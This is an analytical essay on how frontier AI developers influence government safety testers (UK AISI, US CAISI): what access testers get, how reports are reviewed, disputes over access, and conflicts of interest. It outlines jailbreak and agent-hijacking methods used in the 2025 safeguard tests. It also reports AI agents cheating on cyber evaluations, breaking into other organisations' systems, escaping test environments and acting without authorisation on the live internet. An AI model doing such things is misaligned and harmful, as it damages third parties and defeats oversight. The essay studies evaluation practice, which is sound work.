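After choosing a checkpoint, the developer has to decide how much of the model the tester may see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole model, including its internal signals as it runs, and train it further.

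Outside testers mostly work with black-box access or something close to it, sending prompts to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and seeing what comes back. They can't see whether the server adds hidden instructions, filters the answers or uses settings that lower the model's performance. Repeating tasks and comparing scores with the developer's would expose a crude fault, but a small, steady loss of performance would look like a slightly weaker model.

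Deeper access would remove some of this doubt. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can use word probabilities to make their measurements less noisy, and a model's internal signals to find weaknesses they would miss with prompts alone. They also acknowledge that outsiders can analyse word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, which the developer may regard as trade secrets.

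Testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced. If a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. Developers therefore prepare "helpful-only" versions, which are meant to comply with every request. A tester can quickly confirm that such a version no longer refuses, but will find it harder to tell whether it is as capable as the version the public will get. If the developer made it from an earlier checkpoint, or damaged some skills while removing the refusals, it will give worse answers, and the tester may conclude that the public version is safe.

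Testers can partly check the helpful-only version by giving both versions the same harmless tasks in a related field, such as ordinary laboratory biology. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse, its preparation probably went wrong. This check would miss a tendency to withhold help only on dangerous questions, for example by leaving out the crucial step.

### Tools, documentation and limits

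A model that carries out a long task needs a scaffold, which is software that passes it information, runs its commands and lets it try again after an error. AISI can build one without help, because it wrote its own testing framework, Inspect, whose code it publishes. But the developer knows which instructions, tools and settings the model works best with. A tester who uses a poor scaffold will underestimate the model, and she may not find out unless someone at the company tells her.

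A tester can try different prompts and settings herself, but she cannot check much of what the developer tells her about how it trained the model. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. The researchers therefore have little way of knowing whether a model was trained on tasks like the ones in their test, which would inflate its score. Charnock and colleagues complain more broadly that outside evaluators receive limited information that is often impossible to verify.

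Usage limits are easier to see. The developer decides how many requests a tester may send and how quickly, and the tester can report that the allowance was small. These limits can still have a large effect on results. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a lower limit would have made the model look less capable.

A low score does not by itself show that the developer held something back, because testers also impose limits of their own. To compare models over several years, AISI uses a simple scaffold and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of cyber tests. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate the measure.

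The developer also controls when testing can start and when the model is released. In 2024 AISI planned three levels of testing. Light, automated tests would take a week or two, including checks and reporting. Standard tests, with some manual work, would take another one or two weeks, and the most thorough tests would take several weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. That was less time than AISI had planned for even a complete round of light tests.

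To cope with time pressure, AISI does as much as possible in advance. Before it receives a model, its staff write and approve the experiments and a draft of the report, including the kinds of claims they expect to make. They can finalize the prompts and settings only once they have the model. This preparation also limits bias, because neither the tester nor the developer can easily drop an awkward question after seeing the results.

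### Debugging, logs and factual review

When a model fails a task, testers have to find out whether it lacks the skill or whether something else caused the failure, such as a crashed tool, a server timeout, or a filter that cut off the answer. They can check their own logs and include some easy tasks that older models have solved, since failures on those would suggest a fault, but only the developer's engineers can see what went wrong on the developer's side.

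If a model solves 20 of 50 hacking tasks and would have solved 6 more had a technical fault not interrupted them, its score should be 52% instead of 40%. The developer's engineers have little incentive to look for a fault that makes a dangerous skill seem weaker than it is, and much more reason to investigate one that makes the developer's safeguards look weak. The final report could therefore favour the developer even if every correction its engineers offered was accurate. Testers can reduce this risk by investigating unexpectedly low scores as carefully as unexpectedly high ones.

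Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers want to read it because it can show that a model was able to do something but declined, or that it cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a recorded success may not mean that the model did what the task required. The developer decides whether the tester receives the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. A tester who receives only a summary cannot tell what it omits.

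Even testers working inside a company may not see everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant technical data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

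The developer may be able to see the tester's prompts in its own logs. Engineers could then train the next model to handle those prompts, or the prompts could end up in training data by accident. Either would make later scores misleading. AISI therefore wants companies to promise not to log its tests, but it has no obvious way to check whether they keep that promise. NIST says that CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, which may give CAISI more control over who sees the prompts.

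The developer's last chance to influence a test is a factual review of the draft report. Companies can catch mistakes, such as a wrong description of a safeguard, but they can also object to every error that hurts them and overlook the ones that help. Testers can check most corrections against their own records, but they largely have to trust the company's claims about its internal systems. For assessments inside companies, Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the developer see the report first and remove narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether the removals affected the conclusions.

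### The safeguard tests of 2025

In 2025 AISI and CAISI received unusually deep access to the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 September, both companies published accounts of the work.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that the UK's AISI began testing its protections against biological misuse in May. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI's engineers turned off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately, and stopped the system from banning the testers' accounts. They met AISI's team roughly once a week and built special configurations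 in response to its findings.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Others described faults in OpenAI's product setup that let harmful material in or out without alerting its moderation system. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product and to others by improving its policy enforcement or retraining the filters. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks for the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

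CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two security flaws in the released product. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

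Both government testers also examined Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that are Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testers received versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it against more protected ones. Anthropic also gave them documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and let them see the filters' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close.

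The testers got past early filters by hiding misleading instructions in the text and disguising harmful requests. They also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into a universal one. Anthropic patched the flaws involving hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised requests. It redesigned the safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but left the underlying weakness in place.

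These accounts come mainly from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. They don't include the number of attacks the testers tried or list any flaws that remained. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does confirm that the institute's evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The findings also make it unlikely that the companies arranged an easy test, because the testers broke important defences using the means the companies had given them.

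The developer's documents could also bias testing in a subtler way. Anthropic says its documents helped the testers concentrate on promising areas instead of searching blindly. But documents written by a defence's designers will mostly cover weaknesses the designers have already considered. Testers who follow them closely might find many flaws and still miss one that nobody at the company had thought of. A small group working without the documents would be a useful addition.

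Deep access can also make a system look weaker than it is in practice. An ordinary attacker doesn't see a filter's scores, and OpenAI would ban him after repeated attempts. OpenAI points out that AISI found some failures that would be much harder for such an attacker to find. This is a reason to report how much help the testers had, but not to withhold that help, because an attacker with more time or stolen internal documents might find the same flaws.

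### Chinese models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and run it. CAISI has tested such models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, without needing the developer's help. In July 2026, AISI announced that it and CAISI had jointly evaluated another, Kimi K3, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

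A tester that has the model's weights on its own computers knows exactly which version it is testing and can keep a copy to repeat the test years later. It can remove safeguards through further training, record all the model's reasoning and run as many attempts as its computing resources allow. The developer doesn't see the test questions. The tester still lacks reliable information about how the developer trained the model, but it no longer depends on the developer in most other ways.

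Independence from DeepSeek does not make CAISI neutral about it, however, because CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's task as working with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks. NIST later added that CAISI's agreements with developers help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". When CAISI compares American companies with their foreign rivals, it is judging companies it has been told to help, and a finding that the rivals are behind or unsafe would suit its government.

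CAISI may get more help with testing American models than Chinese ones. If OpenAI's engineers explain how to get the best from their model, while CAISI has to work out the best settings for a Chinese model on its own, the American model will gain an advantage unrelated to its ability. The report could then overstate the American lead even if every tester were fair. CAISI could guard against this by spending the same effort on each model and publishing its settings for the Chinese ones, so that others could try to improve on them.

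Joint work with AISI offers some protection, since Britain has less at stake in the success of American companies, though it depends on them for access. AISI has also published findings less favorable to those companies. In another evaluation in July 2026, it found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

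### Does help from engineers bias the results?

Relying on the developer's engineers is risky because they can influence a test at nearly every stage and have a reason to do so. But a tester who refuses their help will probably underestimate the model, and a weak test, even an independent one, could lead a government to conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. In 2024 AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the full ability that a determined user might draw out. It has become more skilled since then, but the models have also become more complicated.

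Honest help from a developer's engineers usually makes the findings worse for the company. Better elicitation reveals more of a model's dangerous skills, and more information about safeguards exposes more of their flaws. A developer that wanted a reassuring report would do better to provide an old checkpoint, a poor helpful-only version and slow answers to technical questions. Engineers therefore threaten these tests more by withholding help than by giving it.

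Companies sometimes want their models to look powerful, even dangerously so, because this may impress customers and investors. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's hacking skills for a similar reason. A developer's engineers could then give testers too much help, for instance by suggesting prompts that contain part of the solution. The testers would report an ability that the model doesn't have on its own.

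AISI already adjusts prompts and tools on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would inflate the score. This practice could deal with much of the problem if the developer's engineers helped freely with the first set and never saw the second. AISI could also run the scored tasks before and after receiving the engineers' advice and publish both results. The difference would show how much the model's score depended on the developer's help, and would give other testers an idea of how far their unaided results might fall short.

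## Does testing by consent limit what testers can find and publish?

A developer that sends testers a weak checkpoint takes some risk, because the testers can later compare it with the public version. The developer can also withhold the model entirely, since AISI and CAISI test unreleased models only with its consent. Either could therefore lose access because a company disliked its last report. AISI did lose some access in 2026, although the American government seems to have had more to do with it than any company's displeasure.

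### What do developers agree to?

AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, as Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that only legislation could make this testing compulsory.

CAISI's agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson called the new versions memoranda of understanding, which usually record what the parties intend to do. Neither party can normally sue if the other changes its mind. Allowing testing is also a weaker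 commitment than promising to submit every new model. Anthropic had a long-standing arrangement with AISI when it withheld Mythos 5.1.

The two governments have named the companies they work with and described the purpose of the agreements in general terms. Neither tester appears to have published the full text of a testing agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much notice a developer must give before a release, whether it may object to a draft report, or what happens if it withdraws. Letting a company delay a report by 30 days while it fixes a flaw is fairly harmless, but if the company could veto the report, the tester would be its consultant. The testers could make the terms clear by publishing a standard agreement without the commercial details.

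### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI?

Washington first restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, summarising Financial Times reporting in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, adds that the order followed the discovery of a jailbreak and covered even foreign employees of American AI companies. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks.

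AISI had already seen both models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release. But the order showed how quickly that access could end, and by August the Cabinet Office had called for an urgent assessment of the risks of losing it.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to vetted American organisations. A British official told the Financial Times that national security staff feared this was the start of a trend. Some of his colleagues suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic would not comment on AISI's exclusion. When it released the model, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

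On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

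The administration soon backed down. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The next day Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not among the companies in the reported request, so his announcement did not confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed giving early access. He was confident that AISI could test the latest generation, but told The Indian Express that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

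Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access returned after 17 days. Seventeen days is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. It is also unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Washington alone was responsible for the June order, which Anthropic could not lawfully ignore, but the companies could have refused the September request. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, describes their choice between withholding models from AISI and angering the White House. A company that refused could reasonably have expected another export order.

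The decision on Mythos 5.1 is harder to attribute. Mint suggests that Anthropic was complying with the White House request, but does not say when the White House made it. The official's remark about a standing policy supports this reading, as does the fact that no organisation outside the United States got the model. But OpenAI gave AISI its GPT-6 Astra model before releasing it the same month. Either American officials had already finished with Astra, or the companies had more freedom than the official implied. Anthropic probably considered what the US government wanted, whether or not it had received a formal request, because it had lost weeks of foreign sales to the June order and had good reason to avoid another.

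If Anthropic made the choice, a binding contract or a British statute could prevent a repeat. Neither would bind the White House, whose intervention was more like a state refusing to admit inspectors than a company quarrelling with its examiner. Who made the choice also affects whom AISI has reason to please. If the US government controls access, British testers might hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass American officials, such as a serious flaw in a model that CAISI had just examined.

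### What would a critical report cost the tester?

A small calculation shows how the fear of losing access could influence a report. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that publishing a critical finding ends a tester's access for good with probability p. Each later round of testing is worth V to the tester. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how much less she values a round for each step she must wait for it. The next round is worth Vd to her today, the one after that Vd², and so on. These sum to Vd/(1 − d), so publication has an expected cost of:

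pVd/(1 − d)

If p = 0.2, V = 1 and d = 0.8, all future rounds together are worth 4, and a one-in-five chance of losing them is an expected loss of 0.8. The tester would publish a finding worth more than 0.8 to her but might soften or leave out one worth less.

AISI's access to unreleased models lets it find flaws before criminals do, so even a conscientious tester could decide that the public is better off if she words one report gently and gets to see the next model. Her wish to protect the public makes this bias difficult to resist, and she may not think of it as bias.

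The result depends heavily on the assumption that she would lose access permanently. If the developer shut her out for only one round, her expected loss would be just 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and few findings would be worth softening to avoid it. The model also assumes that staying silent would keep her access safe. If her access instead had a 25% chance of ending before each round for an unrelated reason, such as an export order, the future rounds would be worth 1.5 instead of 4, and her expected loss from publishing would fall to 0.3. US government interference may therefore have made AISI slightly bolder towards developers, because pleasing them now does less to secure future access.

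Nobody knows the true value of p. A developer that cut off AISI right after a damaging report would lose free, skilled security work and look as if it had something to hide. Both keep p low, especially for serious findings that get a lot of press. At p = 0.05 and the original values of V and d, the cost is 0.2.

The calculation suggests that testers will still publish their most alarming findings and that, if they soften any, it will be the marginal ones. A tester might call a weakness "moderate" instead of "serious", or wait to publish until after the launch. Outsiders would find either very hard to detect.

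### What would a legal right of access change?

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a legal right to test general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) in two situations. It may check whether a developer is obeying the law, if the documents it has requested do not settle the matter. It may also investigate the most capable models for risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

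The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers.

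These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used them to test a model. It can begin with document requests and an informal dialogue with the developer, neither of which has to be public, so it may have started without announcing it. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

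In the illustration above, a secure right of access would reduce p to almost zero and so remove most of the reason to soften a report. But a developer's engineers can comply with an access order and still answer questions slowly. If half the value of each round came from help the law could not compel, a tester who risked losing that help would still face an expected loss of 0.4, half the original figure.

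The European right may also come too late for pre-deployment testing. The Act's duties fall mainly on companies that put a model on the EU market, so the Commission would probably struggle to demand a model that a company had not yet released there. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*, in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya, notes that the more widely available Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, so the Commission could argue that the underlying model was on the market. Anthropic would presumably contest this, and if Washington had banned the transfer, the company could not obey both Washington and the Commission.

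Other countries are considering similar powers. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require developers of the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation, after an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The government has not produced a draft law or said which models the duty would cover, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Australia's AI safety institute would supply technical expertise, and the regulator would handle enforcement.

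The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much the same division of work. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of developers' safety claims and delay or prohibit a release.

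Under this arrangement the regulator would handle disputes over access, and AISI's staff could stay on reasonable terms with the engineers they need. For now the government relies on persuasion. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

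### Who decides what the public reads?

A tester with full access may still be unable to publish what it finds. Developers give testers trade secrets, such as the design of their filters, and expect them to keep these confidential. Publishing a detailed report of an unfixed flaw would also help attackers. Software security researchers have long given companies a deadline to fix a flaw, often 90 days, and published after it passes. A similar default for AI testing would let the developer delay a report but not block it. Some details, such as a working method for getting weapons advice, should stay secret for longer.

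When the tester publishes nothing, the public may learn about a test only from the developer's release documents. The developer then decides which findings to include, how much space to give them and what to place next to them. For example, the news that AISI found several jailbreaks sounds less worrying if the next sentence says the company has fixed them all. The tester can object to a false statement but has less control over emphasis. It would help if AISI published its own short summary on the day of each release, even if the full report came months later.

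Ministers also control some of the information about testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

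The government has not applied this policy consistently. Its minister told the Lords about Mythos and Fable in June, when peers were questioning Britain's influence over AI security. In September, asked by reporters about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had just tested Astra (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon in October. Ministers evidently can name models when it suits them. When they don't, a developer that refuses access benefits, because the public may never learn that it refused.

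Members of Parliament could in principle question AISI about work it hasn't published, but they have had trouble arranging a meeting. In a letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request to meet, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

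In the United States, the White House told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. CAISI continued to evaluate models for other agencies.

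Cairncross's office also made the September request about AISI, so one part of the White House restricted both what the American tester could publish and what the British tester could examine. The office cited security and may have been sincere, since hostile governments could use a public account of a model's hacking skills to choose which model to steal. But this would not justify withholding every assessment, because CAISI could have published the scores and kept the methods secret.

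The halt was announced as a temporary pause but has lasted much longer than that suggested. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. The AP's account of staff reporting informally to a White House office relies on two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

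Neither source said that anyone had altered a finding. But an informal arrangement leaves few records, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if someone at the White House asked for a gentler conclusion. Without published reports, they also could not notice a change in tone.

The Associated Press contrasts this with American car safety testing, in which government staff crash cars into walls and publish the results. Car testers can also buy the cars from a dealer. AI testers can get a model in a similar way only after its release, and then only with all its safeguards on.

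### What has AISI published against developers' interests?

AISI has repeatedly embarrassed the companies that give it access, including during the disputes of 2026. If it were afraid of losing that access, we might expect it to avoid doing so.

In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI cyber test. Anthropic responded that the testers had deliberately removed the model's safeguards and given it internet access, according to Dünya. It also promised to investigate and to do more safety work with independent evaluators. The finding was awkward for AISI too, because its test had let the model act on systems outside the exercise. AISI's decision to publish it suggests that the institute was not mainly concerned with protecting its reputation or its relations with Anthropic.

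Publishing was perhaps less risky than it looks, because AISI was adding to Anthropic's earlier admission that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of the August report, but retaliation is an unlikely motive because the company excluded every foreign organisation, including those that had never criticised it.

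The August report and the flaws AISI made public in earlier models are good evidence that it does not suppress serious findings to please developers, but weaker evidence about minor ones. A tester would publish the discovery that a model attacks systems on its own initiative even at some risk to the tester's access, and in the illustration that finding's value would be well above 0.8. The findings most at risk of being suppressed are smaller and less striking, such as a filter that fails slightly more often than the developer claims.

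If AISI published a complete list of its tests, with the name of each model, the date of the test and whether it published a report, outsiders could check whether the unpublished reports cluster around particular companies or periods of tension. A parliamentary committee could then ask to read those reports in private and compare them with what the developers had published. The list would contain no trade secrets and would be of little use to an attacker, but ministers would have to give up their policy of not saying which models AISI tests.

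## Can a tester be the developer's partner as well as its examiner?

Developers can refuse a test, so AISI and CAISI have good reason to make themselves useful to them. Both help companies make their models safer, and both speak of the companies as partners. UK AISI's home page describes part of its work as "working with AI developers to ensure responsible development". CAISI, the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, uses warmer language. NIST says companies partner with CAISI "for support in evaluating their most capable models", which makes a test sound like a service to the company. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements listed "driving voluntary product improvements" among their benefits. In the same announcement, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said that independent and rigorous measurement was essential.

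CAISI's double role predates the Trump administration. Under its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it got early access to major new models and planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements in return, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

Testers' independence depends more on whether they, or the ministers above them, have conflicting duties than on whether they call developers partners. The word alone proves little, since Britain's tax authority calls taxpayers customers and still fines them.

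### Which duties conflict?

A tester who reports a flaw and later checks whether the company fixed it has no conflict of interest, since ordinary inspectors do this all the time. She does have one if she designs the repair, because she then has to judge her own idea. In practice, reporting a flaw and designing its repair can be hard to separate. If she tells engineers that their filter reads only the last message in a conversation, she has more or less told them what to build.

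In the safeguard tests of 2025, AISI reported flaws to OpenAI and later judged the safeguards substantially stronger. By OpenAI's account, the company made the changes, so AISI seems to have mostly kept to reporting flaws rather than fixing them. That may not always be the case. OpenAI has since spoken of partnering with outside evaluators "to find and fix security vulnerabilities", as CyberScoop reported, and helping with the fixes would weaken an evaluator's independence.

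Joint research with a developer can be awkward for a tester, depending on the subject. In December 2025 AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind covering joint publications and shared data. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial topics, AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) adds a third, models that follow instructions but harm the user's wellbeing. A study of the labour market is unlikely to affect AISI's tests of Gemini. But developers monitor chains of thought to catch misbehaving models, so the method is a safeguard. If AISI helps Google improve it and Google then relies on it, AISI will have to judge a safeguard that its own staff helped develop.

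Ministers, rather than the testers who work under them, attract investment and buy software. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre in Britain has some reason to dislike a report that the company's model is dangerous. Before the government buys a model, it wants to know about every flaw, but once the model is answering questions from the public, a published flaw embarrasses the department that chose it. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises a related worry, that officials who depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions.

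### Britain's agreements with three developers

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then AISI's parent, signed separate memoranda of understanding with three developers. None of the memoranda is legally binding.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and AISI would continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and "work together to mitigate these risks". The government and Anthropic would also explore how AI could help people find government information online. Their plans for the economy included supporting start-ups, securing AI supply chains and using Anthropic's data on how people use its models. The technology department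 later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which would begin by helping people find work. Anthropic says this project builds on the memorandum.

Kyle signed the second memorandum in July with Sam Altman of OpenAI, and OpenAI (2025) announced it as a partnership "to deliver AI-driven growth". The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer than the others. OpenAI might take part in AI Growth Zones, where the government wants data centres built faster. It would also help find uses for AI across government, including in justice, defence and education. On security, the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, joint safety research, and "partnering to develop safeguards". That last item comes closer than anything in the other two memoranda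 to making AISI a designer of what it tests. The government already used OpenAI's technology. According to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, officials sort public responses to consultations with Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o.

The most specific agreement is the 36-month one that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and to do joint research on safety and security. It would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, give British scientists priority access to its scientific models, and support automated laboratories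 in the UK. The company also backed the wider technology deal between Britain and the United States. When it announced the memorandum, the UK government (2025) said that deal had helped to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone.

Only the Google memorandum mentions conflicts of interest. Neither side intends to do anything that could create one "in relation to any future procurements". This protects Google's rivals when the government buys software, but it doesn't protect the impartiality of AISI's tests of Google's models. The department could have added that the other parts of the deal would not affect what AISI finds or publishes.

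In each case one minister agreed to security research and commercial plans in the same document. No public evidence suggests that anyone traded a lenient report for a data centre. But the memoranda are not binding, so a company unhappy with a report could drop an investment without breaching any obligation, and ministers know this. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 may have separated the testers somewhat from the officials who negotiate with developers, depending on where those officials went.

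CAISI's position is similar, because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain lists promoting AI exports ("the full stack of chips, data centers, and models") alongside closer work between CAISI and AISI.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project?

Some developers also contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund AISI runs for research on making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15m, and it had grown to £27m by February 2026.

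OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of that total. Microsoft also pledged support, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no amount. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered researchers up to £5m in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic is also contributing computing power, but gives no figure. The other backers include AISI itself, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British public research funders and several philanthropies.

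The first round drew more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the whole £27m went to those 60, the average grant was about £450,000. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with help from an assigned expert, called a "research sponsor". A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the revised proposals.

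The developers could have some influence over which projects are funded. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that can go ahead. Both can be true, because OpenAI's money arrived after experts had reviewed the first round. In a later round, OpenAI could presumably score applications like any other funder. UK AISI's *How to apply* says funders other than AISI may also attach their own terms to grants.

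Two members of the advisory board have ties to developers. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Transformer notes that Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, a less direct role than choosing individual grants.

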